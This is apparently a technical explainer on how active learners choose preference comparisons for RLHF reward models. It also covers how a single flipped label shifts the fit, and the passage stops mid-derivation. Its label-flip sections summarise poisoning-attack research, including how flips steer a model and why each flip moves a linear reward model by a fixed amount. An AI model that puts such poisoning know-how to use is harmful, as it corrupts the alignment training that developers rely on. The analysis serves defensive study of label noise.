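# Uncertainty-based selection of preference comparisons and the influence of a single flipped label

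## How does a reward model learn from comparisons, and what does an active learner choose?

A reward model is a program that assigns a number, the reward, to a language model's response to a prompt. Developers fit it to human choices between pairs of responses, so that the responses people prefer get higher rewards, and then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human choices are expensive to collect, and some of them are wrong. To collect fewer, developers can let an algorithm, called an active learner, pick the pairs that people compare. Active learners often favour pairs whose outcome the current reward model can hardly predict. A mistaken label on such a pair might also change the reward model the most.

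### Preference labels

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the standard pipeline in three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on demonstrations by human writers. Second, they collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Third, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to raise its reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The pipeline relies on comparisons because people find it much easier to choose the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

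A preference label records one such choice. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from a public dataset, two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the labeller preferred that answer. The label does not record how much better it was. The preferred response may not even be good. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, that both responses may be wrong and the winner may just be less wrong. Some labellers mark the strength of their preference on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce these marks to a winner and a loser before training.

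Developers still use human labels, though rarely alone. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes a reward model trained only on human preference data. The developers combined its scores with those of AI judges and automatic checks. That reward model outputs its scores as text, so the formulas below fit it only loosely. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system whose training relies on reward models of exactly the kind below. According to Lambert, no one outside the companies knows how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people rather than other AI systems. He puts a smaller contract for human labels at about $500,000.

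### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to rewards, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give its original form: every player has a positive strength, and a player's chance of winning a match is that player's share of the two strengths combined. If the reward is the logarithm of the strength, the chance p that the first response wins depends only on a difference:

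p = 1/(1 + exp(−m))

Here m is the reward margin, the reward of the first response minus the reward of the second. It is measured in log-odds, so the odds that the first response wins are exp(m) to one. A margin of 0 gives a win probability of 0.50. A margin of 1 gives odds of about 2.7 to one, or a probability of 0.73, and a margin of 3 gives about 20 to one, or 0.95. A comparison is a near tie when the margin is close to zero and lopsided when it is large in either direction. Adding ten to every reward would not change these probabilities, so a reward is meaningful only relative to other rewards.

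In a league table each player has a separate strength, and there are plenty of matches to estimate it from. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, cite a public ranking of 130 chatbots with more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per chatbot on average. Reward modelling is nothing like this. A response typically meets one other response, once, and the reward model must then score responses that nobody has compared with anything. The remedy is to compute the reward from features, an approach that Sun and colleagues trace to a 1973 paper by Springall. For a language model, the features are usually the numbers in the network's last layer after it has read the prompt and the response; Liu and colleagues list 4,096 of them for one widely used model, LLaMA 7B. The reward is a weighted sum of the features. If z is the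 feature vector of the first response minus that of the second, and θ is the vector of weights, the reward margin is

m = z·θ

Fitting the model means choosing θ. Write y = 1 if the labeller chose the first response and y = 0 if the labeller chose the second. The logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual label is

y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)

and the fit is the θ that makes the sum of these terms as large as possible, usually minus a small penalty on large weights, the regularisation term. Statisticians will recognise logistic regression, with feature differences as inputs and choices as outputs. The only oddity is that it has no constant term, since a constant would favour whichever response happened to come first.

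The model is a simplification. Fang and colleagues note that if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce their choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the model as a local approximation to a messier process, useful mainly because it yields a simple quantity to minimise. The results below depend on how well this approximation holds.

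### The information in one comparison

Fisher information is the standard measure of how much a single label narrows down the weights. It measures how sharply the log-probability above curves as the weights change. The sharper the curve, the more a small error in the weights lowers the probability of the data, and so the fewer values of the weights remain about equally plausible.

The derivation takes two steps. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the margin works out as y − p, the gap between the label and the prediction. Since m = z·θ, the slope with respect to the weights is (y − p)·z. For the second step, differentiate again. The label y and the vector z are fixed, so only p moves, and its rate of change with respect to the margin is p(1 − p). Call this v. The second derivative is therefore −v·z·zᵀ, where z·zᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the product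 of the jth and kth components of z. Fisher information is the same matrix with the sign reversed:

v·z·zᵀ

The information in a comparison does not depend on its label y, so an active learner can estimate it before anyone labels the comparison, using p from the current fit.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, explain the formula through its two factors. The factor v is the variance of the outcome, which measures how uncertain the result is. It peaks at 0.25 for an exact tie and falls to 0.20 at a margin of 1 and 0.045 at a margin of 3, so a comparison with a margin of 3 carries less than a fifth of the information of a tie with the same z. They liken such a lopsided comparison to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals almost nothing about either player.

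The matrix z·zᵀ shows which direction in weight space the pair gives information about. If two responses differ only in length, comparing them gives information about the weight for length and leaves the other weights unchanged. The information also grows with the size of the difference, so doubling z while v stays the same quadruples it.

Two near ties can therefore teach the reward model very different amounts. The margin is close to zero when the responses are practically the same, so that z is close to zero, but also when they differ a great deal in ways that cancel out or that people do not care about. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of near-identical responses. The prompt asked for the sentiment of a remark about water intake, and the sixteen sampled responses included "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A labeller's choice between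 those two would be nearly random and would teach the reward model almost nothing. The paper's algorithm ranked that pair as the least informative of all.

### The uncertainty of a margin

Adding up the information over all the labelled comparisons gives the information matrix:

H = sum of v·z·zᵀ + λ·I

The last term comes from regularisation; λ is the strength of the penalty and I the identity matrix. Standard theory, which Shen and colleagues summarise, says that with enough data the fitted weights scatter around the true ones in a roughly normal distribution, whose covariance matrix is approximately the inverse H⁻¹. A reward margin is a weighted sum of those weights, so its variance follows directly:

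s = zᵀH⁻¹z

This is the margin uncertainty of a pair. It is large when few of the labelled comparisons tested the direction z.

A toy case shows how s differs from v. Suppose a reward model has two features, formality and correctness, and people are indifferent to formality (weight 0) but value correctness (weight 1). The dataset holds 100 comparisons in which the responses differ by one unit of formality alone, and 4 in which they differ by one unit of correctness alone, and λ is 1. The entry of H for formality is 100 × 0.25 + 1 = 26, and for correctness it is 4 × 0.197 + 1, about 1.8. A new pair that differs by one unit of formality has a margin of 0 with a standard error of about 0.2, while one that differs by one unit of correctness has a margin of 1 with a standard error of about 0.75. The outcome of the formality pair is as uncertain as possible, but another comparison would add little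 information about its margin, because the data are already good evidence that people are split. The outcome of the correctness pair is easier to predict, but its margin is much less certain.

The formula for s is an approximation, and a rough one for real reward models. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) uses the same quantity, without the regularisation term, to put a confidence interval around a margin. The theorem it relies on assumes that earlier labels did not influence which pairs were chosen later, but an active learner uses those labels to choose pairs. The theorem also requires s to be tiny for every labelled pair, which implies that a model with 4,096 features would need more than seven billion labels. In neural networks, the features also shift during training. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the last-layer features as fixed while they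 choose pairs, then retrain the whole network on the new labels. Even so, s can help show where labels are scarce, but it is not an exact error bar.

### The active-learning loop

An active learner starts with a pool of unlabelled comparisons and a reward model fitted to a few labelled ones. In each round, it scores the unlabelled pairs by the estimated usefulness of their labels, sends the highest-scoring pairs to labellers, adds the answers to the dataset and refits the reward model. It repeats this until the budget runs out. Active learners differ in their scoring rule. An entropy selector, for instance, picks the pairs whose predicted win probability is closest to one half, while an information-gain selector picks those whose labels should most reduce the uncertainty about the reward model's weights.

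Each round of Shen and colleagues' experiments began with 500 prompts and ten responses to each, which makes 22,500 possible pairs. From a random 20,000 of these, the selector chose between 125 and 1,000 for labelling, depending on the run. Existing reward models supplied the labels in place of humans, as is common in this research. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind used batches of 64 prompts. For each prompt, their algorithm sampled sixteen responses and picked the pair on which a hundred slightly different reward estimates disagreed most about the win probability. It updated both the reward model and the language model after each batch.

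With fewer than 20,000 labels, the DeepMind algorithm matched a conventional pipeline that used 200,000. Selection accounts for only part of that gain, because a version that updated the models just as often but chose its pairs at random also beat the conventional pipeline. The labels in all these runs came from a simulator trained on human feedback. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report results as good as those of fixed datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labels. Labels arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks in the commercial contracts that Lambert describes, so a developer buying labels this way cannot refit after every answer.

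### Label flips

Each label in such a small, carefully chosen dataset has more influence on the reward model, which makes labeling errors more worrying. A label flip swaps the recorded winner and loser of one comparison. In the notation above, y becomes 1 − y, and the pair of responses stays the same. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) notes that annotation errors in two-way preference data take this form, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) finds noisy labels throughout public preference datasets, whatever the source of the annotations.

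Labelling errors are probably more common when the two responses have similar rewards. Sun and colleagues assume this, citing psychological work on how people choose between similar options. But errors are hard to define in these comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, when the rewards differ by 1, 27 per cent of honest labels favour the response with the lower reward, and the data cannot be used to distinguish these labels from misclicks.

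Some flips are deliberate. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, distinguish random annotation errors from attacks that reverse selected labels to steer the trained model towards a chosen target. They consider such attacks plausible in practice because an attacker need not add many new comparisons to the dataset. An attacker looks for labels that will influence the model rather than reversing whichever ones come up, as a tired labeller does. For any particular comparison, though, the fitting procedure receives the same reversed y in both cases, so the same mathematics applies.

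The flip effect of a comparison is the difference between two fits, one with its label as given and one with that label reversed and all other data unchanged. Fitting the model twice gives the effect directly, while influence functions use calculus to approximate it without the second fit. Its size depends on what one measures, since the same flip may change some reward margins a lot and the predicted win probabilities only a little. For a given selector and measure of change, the question is whether the pairs with the highest selection scores also have the largest flip effects.

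## Which comparisons do uncertainty and information-gain selectors prefer?

Entropy selectors pick near ties, but information-gain selectors often pick other pairs. They skip a near tie that earlier labels have already measured well, and when responses differ along a single feature direction, they rank a pair with a win probability of about 0.92 above any pair closer to a tie. Two developers who start with the same pool and reward model but use different selectors can therefore end up depending on quite different labels.

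### Entropy

The entropy of a comparison's predicted outcome is

−p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p)

where p is again the modelled chance that the first response wins. Measured in bits (with logarithms to base 2), it is 1 for an exact tie, 0.84 at a margin of 1 and 0.28 at a margin of 3. It falls steadily as the margin moves away from zero in either direction. Ranking pairs by entropy therefore gives the same order as ranking them by outcome variance v, or simply by how close the margin is to zero. Nothing else about the pair affects its score. A choice between two paraphrases scores the same as a choice between a terse expert answer and a long friendly one, provided the model gives each side an even chance.

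Machine-learning researchers usually call this rule uncertainty sampling, and Zhao and Jun cite its use in text classifiers in the 1990s. The reasoning is that if a model is already 95 per cent sure of a label, collecting that label mostly confirms its prediction. Shen and colleagues plotted the comparisons chosen for an artificial reward with two peaks on a plane. The entropy selector compared points with similar estimated rewards, and the overall pattern looked much like random selection.

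The score depends on how p is computed. Most selectors take it from a single fitted reward model. A Bayesian model averages over all the weights that remain plausible, which pulls the prediction towards one half when the margin is uncertain. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, use a standard approximation that divides the margin by √(1 + π·s/8) before converting it to a probability. A pair with a margin of 3 and a margin uncertainty s of 9 then has a win probability of 0.80 instead of 0.95. Entropy computed this way reflects some of the uncertainty about the weights, but mixes it with the randomness of the labeller's choice.

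### Information gain

Information-gain selectors are designed to isolate the uncertainty about the weights. One common criterion, D-optimality, comes from classical experimental design. The weights that remain plausible given the labels so far form an ellipsoid, whose volume shrinks as the determinant of the information matrix H grows. A D-optimal selector chooses the comparison that most increases this determinant.

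For a single comparison the calculation is short. A new label changes H to H + v·z·zᵀ, and a standard identity gives the new determinant:

det(H + v·z·zᵀ) = det(H)·(1 + v·s)

The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant, so its logarithm falls by

½·log(1 + v·s)

This is the D-optimal gain, which rises with the outcome variance v and the margin uncertainty s and is close to zero if either of them is. Shen and colleagues also tested a simpler version that ignores earlier labels and computes the determinant from the new batch alone. That version cannot rank single pairs when there is more than one feature, because the matrix v·z·zᵀ then has a determinant of zero.

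Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), which Houlsby and colleagues proposed in 2011, gives nearly the same score but calculates it differently. It measures how much information a label is expected to give about the weights, by taking the entropy of the averaged prediction and subtracting the average entropy of the predictions made by each plausible set of weights. The score is zero if every plausible reward model predicts an even split, because the two entropies are then equal. It is high if half of the models predict a clear win for one response and half predict a clear win for the other.

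When s is small, the subtraction simplifies. A small change in the margin changes p by v times as much, so across the plausible weights p has a variance of about v²·s. Entropy, in natural logarithms, is a concave function of p with second derivative −1/v. Averaging over the spread of p therefore lowers it by about half of 1/v times that variance:

½·(1/v)·v²·s = ½·v·s

The D-optimal gain approaches the same value when s is small, since log(1 + x) is close to x for small x. The two differ when s is large. One binary label can reveal at most log 2, or about 0.69, but for an exact tie the D-optimal formula exceeds that limit once s passes 12, a standard error of about 3.5 on the margin. This can happen early in data collection, when there are few labels and regularisation is weak.

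Some selectors leave v out. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) selects comparisons for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and treats the language model's own probabilities as an implicit reward. Its score is a version of √s that uses the gradients of this implicit reward as features. A full gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so *ActiveDPO* compresses it with a random projection, for example to 8,192 numbers. A pair scores high if it differs from the pairs already labelled, whether or not its outcome is in doubt. This can waste labels on pairs whose outcome is already predictable. However, when a direction is new, v is unreliable because it is computed from an unreliable estimate of the margin.

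### An open outcome and an uncertain estimate

A predicted win probability of one half can mean that people are split, or that the reward model has not learned which response they prefer. Machine learning researchers call the randomness of the outcome aleatoric uncertainty and the lack of knowledge about the model epistemic uncertainty. Collecting more labels reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

The toy reward model from the previous section shows the difference. It was trained on 100 labelled comparisons that tested formality and 4 that tested correctness, with a regularisation strength of 1. Here it also has a third feature, humour, that no labelled comparison has tested. Regularisation keeps the weight on humour at zero, so the model predicts a margin of zero for a pair that differs only in humour. The table gives the scores for new pairs that differ by one unit of a single feature.

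| Pair differs in | Margin m | Outcome variance v | Margin uncertainty s | Entropy (bits) | D-optimal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| Humour | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.112 |
| Correctness | 1 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.052 |

An entropy selector scores the formality and humour pairs equally and ranks both above the correctness pair. An information-gain selector ranks humour first and formality last, and the gain for humour is more than twenty times the gain for formality. People may love jokes or hate them, and one label starts to show which. For the formality pair, another hundred labels would reduce the standard error of the margin only from 0.20 to 0.14.

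The selectors also behave differently as labels accumulate. If people are indifferent to humour, then after n labels on such pairs the product v·s is 1/(n + 4), so the gain from another label is roughly inversely proportional to n. The entropy stays at 1 bit, so if the pool is full of such pairs, an entropy selector can keep choosing them until the budget runs out.

### Unsettled winners

A developer may not need precise weights. If the reward model only has to pick the right winner, it is enough to know that a margin lies between 2 and 8. An interval from −0.1 to 0.3 is far narrower but leaves the winner uncertain. Zhao and Jun build their selectors on this observation. Their design divides the width of each margin's confidence interval by the size of the margin and allocates labels to minimize the largest of these ratios. Up to a constant, the ratio is √s/|m|.

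They also propose a simpler rule that picks one pair at a time and subtracts the margin instead of dividing by it:

c·√s − |m|

Here c sets the confidence level. The score is the amount by which the interval must shrink before it excludes zero, and it is negative once the winner is clear. With c = 2, roughly 95 per cent confidence, the humour pair scores 2.0, the correctness pair 0.50 and the formality pair 0.39. The subtracting rule therefore ranks the formality pair, the well-measured tie, last, as information gain does. The ratio does not rank it last, because the ratio is infinite for both ties.

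The subtracting rule can need far fewer labels than a rule that looks only at interval widths. Zhao and Jun analyse a case with d features and one pair per feature, in which one pair has a small margin ε and the rest have a margin of 1. A rule that always picks the widest interval samples all the pairs almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² labels. Their subtracting rule stops asking about the easy pairs once their winners are clear, and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 features and a smallest margin of 0.1, these expressions come to 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

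The theory assumes that no pair is an exact tie. The number of labels needed to find a pair's winner grows without limit as its margin approaches zero, and if people are evenly split, there is no winner. Once the subtracting rule has settled all the clear pairs, it uses every remaining label on tied or nearly tied ones.

### Lopsided comparisons can be more informative

If two pairs have the same margin uncertainty s, the one closer to a tie always has the larger information gain, because its v is larger. But two pairs rarely have the same s, because s grows with the square of the feature difference. A larger feature difference often means a larger margin too.

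Suppose the pairs in a pool all differ along one feature direction, such as correctness, by different amounts. Doubling the difference doubles the margin m and quadruples s, so v·s is proportional to m²·v for any nonzero feature weight. This product grows roughly as m² when the margin is small, but v falls almost exponentially when it is large, so the product peaks at an intermediate margin.

Calculus locates it. The rate of change of v with the margin is v·(1 − 2p), and 1 − 2p equals −tanh(m/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. Setting the derivative of m²·v to zero gives

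m·tanh(m/2) = 2

whose positive solution is m ≈ 2.4. At that margin the favoured response wins about 92 per cent of the time, or eleven times out of twelve.

| Reward margin m | Win probability | Outcome variance v | m²·v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.249 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.283 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.089 |

An entropy selector would choose the pair at the top of the table, which carries less than one per cent as much information as the pair at 2.4. The top pair's responses are nearly identical, like the "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." that the DeepMind algorithm ranked last. Any win probability between about 0.86 and 0.96 gives at least 90 per cent of the maximum information. In the toy model, a pair that differs by 2.4 units of correctness has a D-optimal gain of 0.110, almost the same as that of the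 untested humour pair.

Choosing comparisons is like using a crude balance to find out how much heavier lead is than wood. With two tiny chips, the balance's errors would hide the difference. Larger blocks show it better, until they are so large that the balance tips too reliably for another weighing to reveal anything new.

The result holds only within one direction, and only if the pool contains differences that large. If people are indifferent to a feature, its weight is zero and the margin stays at zero however much the responses differ, so the most informative pair is the one with the largest available difference, even though it is a tie. A near tie whose large differences cancel out has both a high v and a high s, so it is more informative than any lopsided pair with the same s. Information gain therefore favours large differences with somewhat uncertain outcomes, whether or not they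 are ties. Shen and colleagues similarly describe the ideal as broad coverage of the feature space with moderate reward differences.

A selector uses estimated margins, so if the reward model is overconfident, a pair with an estimated win probability of 0.92 may be a near tie.

### Experiments on reward models and rankings

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules, including entropy, both D-optimal rules, a batch version of BALD and a rule that picks the largest predicted reward difference. They used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with responses from three open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each reward model on 2,000 new prompts with 500 responses each, measuring how well it ordered the responses and how good its top choice was. Both D-optimal rules produced better reward models from the same number of labels than the other rules did, and their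 results varied less across the five runs.

The D-optimal rules also beat BALD, although the two scores are nearly the same for a single pair. Shen and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the choice of priors, which are the assumptions about the weights before any labels arrive. Their D-optimal rules treat only the last layer of the network as uncertain and fit the earlier layers to the data, while the BALD variant needs priors for the earlier layers too. How a selector estimates s may matter as much as the formula it uses s in.

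Another result from Shen and colleagues fits the account of near ties above. In some runs, the labeller could compare responses to different prompts, which helped every rule, and entropy most of all. They do not explain why, but the information formula suggests a reason. Among ten answers to the same question, the two closest in reward are often near copies, so their z is small. Answers to two different questions can have equal rewards and still differ in almost everything, so near ties across prompts carry more information.

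Zhao and Jun tested their subtracting rule on a public Anthropic dataset of human choices between chatbot responses. They kept the language model fixed, trained only a linear reward on its features and added labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, their rule predicted held-out choices better than five alternatives. D-optimal selection did well early and then improved slowly, while entropy-style selection (the smallest estimated margin) started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses, and judged the picks with two larger reward models. The subtracting rule again did best, but its lead over D-optimal selection was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

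They attribute the slowdown of D-optimal selection to its not using the labels it collects, but their formula for it includes v, which depends on the current fit and therefore on those labels. A better explanation, based on their theory, is that late in the process a D-optimal selector still uses labels to estimate margins more precisely in comparisons whose winners are already clear.

Pure entropy selection can fail badly, as an artificial test by Zhao and Jun shows. They built a pool of 100 pairs with 15 features. Sixty were easy pairs, with clear margins and feature differences that pointed in many directions. The other forty were hard pairs, with margins below 0.1 and feature differences that lay close to a single line and were 0.15 times as long as those of the easy pairs. Selecting the smallest margins concentrated the labels on the hard pairs and left the winners of many easy pairs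 uncertain. By the information formula, one label on an easy pair carried about 35 to 40 times as much information as one on a hard pair. After 20,000 labels, entropy-style selection had settled far fewer winners than any other method, including random choice. The pool was designed to separate the methods, and the score measured the same outcome the new selector targets, so the test shows that this failure is possible but not how common it is.

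Jayasinghe and colleagues study a different setting, comparative judgement, in which teachers rank essays by comparing them two at a time. They simulated 5 to 25 essays, 5 to 30 comparisons per essay and five levels of noise, with 50 runs of each combination, and measured the share of pairs that the final ranking put in the wrong order. Pairwise entropy gave the most accurate rankings at the four lower noise levels. At the highest level, a rule that picks comparisons to spread the estimated strengths apart, relative to their uncertainty, was more accurate. With ten essays and 100 comparisons at that level, its median error was 7 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for entropy. Entropy still recovered the probabilities of each essay's possible ranks more accurately.

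Two features of this setting favour entropy. First, each essay has its own strength, so the feature difference z has the same length for every pair, and there are no near-duplicates to waste labels on, as there are in reward modelling. Second, the goal is a ranking, and most ranking errors are between neighbouring essays, which are the near ties that entropy selects.

The benefit of choosing comparisons selectively depends on the noise level. When two essays are 15 marks apart, the typical spread of ability in the simulations, the better one wins with probability 0.98 at the second-highest noise level and 0.86 at the highest. The variance of the outcome therefore rises from about 0.02 to 0.12, and comparisons between essays of different quality become worth making. Jayasinghe and colleagues give another, compatible explanation, which is that selecting by entropy yields pairs whose outcomes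 are mostly noise.

Their results also suggest that looking further ahead does not always help. A rule that estimated how much each comparison would reduce uncertainty about the ranks was the worst of the six at a moderate noise level. In a test with 15 essays, it compared 99 per cent of all possible pairs, while the entropy selector compared 49 per cent. When the entropy selector had to choose some pairs at random, it covered more of the possible pairs, but its rankings were no more accurate.

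### Training language models directly

The evidence is more divided when the comparisons train a language model directly. An early result favoured near ties. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-3-8B with DPO on pairs chosen from eight of its own responses to each prompt and labelled by another model. Choosing the pair with the smallest predicted margin gave a better model than choosing at random, and choosing the largest margin gave a worse one. The order was the same when they drew one pair per prompt and chose among the prompts. Over three rounds of training, the smallest-margin rule kept improving the model, while the gains from random selection faded.

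*ActiveUltraFeedback*, a 2026 study by Melikidze and colleagues, supports the opposite conclusion. Thirty open models generated the candidate responses, and a language model scored them to decide the winners. The researchers compared nine ways of choosing pairs, two of them new. DRTS draws plausible rewards at random and pairs the responses with the highest and lowest draws. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible reward gap. This amounts to adding the uncertainty to the predicted margin, whereas Zhao and Jun subtract the margin from the uncertainty. The table shows how much some of these methods improved a language model, averaged over four benchmarks, and a reward model on RewardBench 2. Scores run from 0 to 1.

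| Method | Pair chosen | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | most uncertain win probability | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| MaxMin | best and worst according to the judge | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | responses of a large and a small model | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DRTS | highest and lowest plausible rewards | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | largest plausible gap | +0.120 | +0.339 |

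InfoMax is the closest of the nine methods to an information-gain selector. It selects for the widest interval around the win probability, which is roughly v times as wide as the interval around the margin. It did slightly better than random choice for the reward model. For the language model, it did worse than random choice on all four benchmarks, while methods that selected for large gaps did far better. DeltaQwen, which needs no labels because it assumes that the larger model wins, produced the best language model and the worst reward model.

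A reward model uses a comparison to estimate weights, whereas DPO also uses it as an example of what to write and what to avoid. A clearly good answer paired with a clearly bad one is a useful example even if the label is predictable, so the language-model column is weak evidence of which labels are most informative in Fisher's sense. The reward-model column is more relevant, and DeltaUCB came first in it. This may be because DeltaUCB selects for uncertainty as well as a gap, and because large gaps between such varied responses come with large feature differences.

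The two DPO studies conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different selection methods on different pools. None of Melikidze and colleagues' nine methods simply picks the smallest margin. Yang and colleagues' candidates all came from one model, and their labeller agreed with the predicted winner on only 61 to 63 per cent of the largest-margin pairs, against 54 to 55 per cent of the smallest. Most pairs with a large predicted margin therefore had no clear winner for the labeller. Melikidze and colleagues' candidates came from 30 models of very different ability, so a large predicted margin is more likely to be real.

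## Does a flipped label change the estimate most on the pairs the selector prefers?

A flipped label changes the estimate most on the pairs an information-gain selector prefers, if the change is measured in the pair's own predicted win probability. Ranking pairs by information gain gives nearly the same order as ranking them by this change. If the change is measured in the reward margin instead, the order can reverse, so that a flip on a lopsided comparison moves the estimate more than a flip on an equally well-covered near tie. An entropy selector ignores coverage, so its top pairs can include some on which a flip changes almost nothing.

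### Influence functions

An influence function measures how fast a fitted model changes as the weight of one training example changes slightly. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to find observations that distort a fit, and Koh and Liang brought it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

For a linear reward model the derivation is short. At the fitted weights, the pulls of all the comparisons balance the pull of the regularisation penalty:

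sum of (y − p)·z − λ·θ = 0

Now let one comparison count c times instead of once. Each extra unit of c adds (y − p)·z to the left-hand side, so the weights have to shift until the total is zero again. The information matrix gives the rate at which the total falls as the weights move, and therefore

dθ/dc = H₊⁻¹·(y − p)·z

Here H₊ = H + v·z·zᵀ is the information matrix with this comparison included, and H is the matrix without it. The factor y − p measures how surprising the label is. The vector z gives the direction in which the label pulls the weights, and H₊⁻¹ determines how far they move in that direction.

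Instead of refitting the model without the comparison, we can estimate the result by assuming that this rate stays constant as c falls from one to zero. The estimate is approximate because the rate changes slightly.

### Adding, removing and flipping a label

Most work on influence functions concerns removing data, but developers who use active learning care more about adding it, since every new label joins the dataset. Flipping a label is equivalent to removing it and adding the opposite one, and it pulls on the weights with a different strength than removal or addition alone. The table gives this pull as a multiple of z for a tie and for a lopsided comparison with a margin of 3, which the favourite wins 95 per cent of the time.

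| Operation | Tie | Margin 3, favourite won | Margin 3, underdog won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or remove the label | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Flip the label | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding or removing a label pulls on the estimate in proportion to how surprising the label is. The pull is small if the favourite wins and large if the underdog wins. Averaged over the two outcomes, weighted by their modelled probabilities, the surprise is 2v, which is 0.50 for the tie and 0.09 for the lopsided comparison. A new label on a near tie therefore pulls harder on average, which is probably why near ties are intuitively seen as the influential pairs.

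Flips do not follow this pattern. Reversing a favourite's win takes away a pull of 0.05 in one direction and adds a pull of 0.95 in the other, which makes 1 in total. Reversing an underdog's win also makes 1, and so does either flip on a tie. In symbols, the change is

(1 − y − p)·z − (y − p)·z = (1 − 2y)·z

and 1 − 2y is either 1 or −1. The win probability has cancelled out. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove this as their Theorem 3.1 for a version of DPO with fixed features, where the shift also carries a constant scale factor. They extend it to linear Bradley–Terry reward models, where the shift is exactly z or −z. The same cancellation appears in *DIVINE* (2021), a paper on finding influential training points, which uses it to approximate a logistic regression trained with one label reversed.

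The result can also be seen without calculus. Rearranging the balance equation above puts the labels into a single term, the sum of y·z over the dataset. With fixed features, labels can affect a linear reward model only through that sum. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* to work out which sets of label changes have the same effect. A flip adds z to the sum or subtracts it, whatever the margin. Flips can therefore cancel if, for example, two comparisons have the same z and the formal response won one and lost the other. Reversing both labels then leaves the reward model unchanged.

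Unlike flip effects, removal influence can be used to find wrong labels. Koh and Liang took a training set of 4,147 emails labelled as spam or not spam, reversed 10 per cent of the labels and fitted a logistic regression. They then simulated a reviewer who checked the emails in order of each one's influence on its own loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label). This repaired the dataset with fewer checks than a random order or an order based on loss.

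A comparison's influence on its own loss has size (y − p)²·zᵀH₊⁻¹z. At a margin of 3, this is about 400 times as large when the label says the underdog won as when it says the favourite won, so a flipped label stands out if the favourite actually won. At an exact tie, the influence is the same for both labels. A reviewer who checks comparisons from the largest influence to the smallest will therefore find flips on lopsided comparisons and mostly miss those on near ties.

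### The pair's own margin and win probability

A constant pull of z does not mean a constant change in the reward model, because some directions give way more easily than others. Apart from the sign, a flip moves the weights by about

H₊⁻¹z

and therefore moves the pair's own margin by zᵀH₊⁻¹z. It helps to rewrite this in terms of the margin uncertainty s = zᵀH⁻¹z. A standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives the inverse of H₊:

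H₊⁻¹ = H⁻¹ − v·H⁻¹z·zᵀH⁻¹/(1 + v·s)

Multiplying by z on both sides gives s − v·s²/(1 + v·s), which simplifies to

effect on the margin = s/(1 + v·s)

This is also the margin's variance after the pair is labelled, so a flipped label can move the margin further when more uncertainty remains. The reciprocal of the effect is 1/s + v, the margin's precision before labelling plus the information the label added. A larger outcome variance v, as in a near tie, therefore makes the margin less responsive to a flip, because the label adds more information and leaves the margin less uncertain.

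To get the effect on the win probability, multiply by v, since a small change in the margin changes the probability by v times as much:

h = v·s/(1 + v·s)

Statisticians call h the leverage of the observation. It lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much a fitted value changes with its own label. A leverage of 0.2 means switching the label from a loss to a win raises the fitted win probability by about 0.2.

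### Leverage and information gain

The D-optimal gain from labelling a pair is ½·log(1 + v·s). From the formula for h,

1 − h = 1/(1 + v·s)

so that

information gain = −½·log(1 − h)

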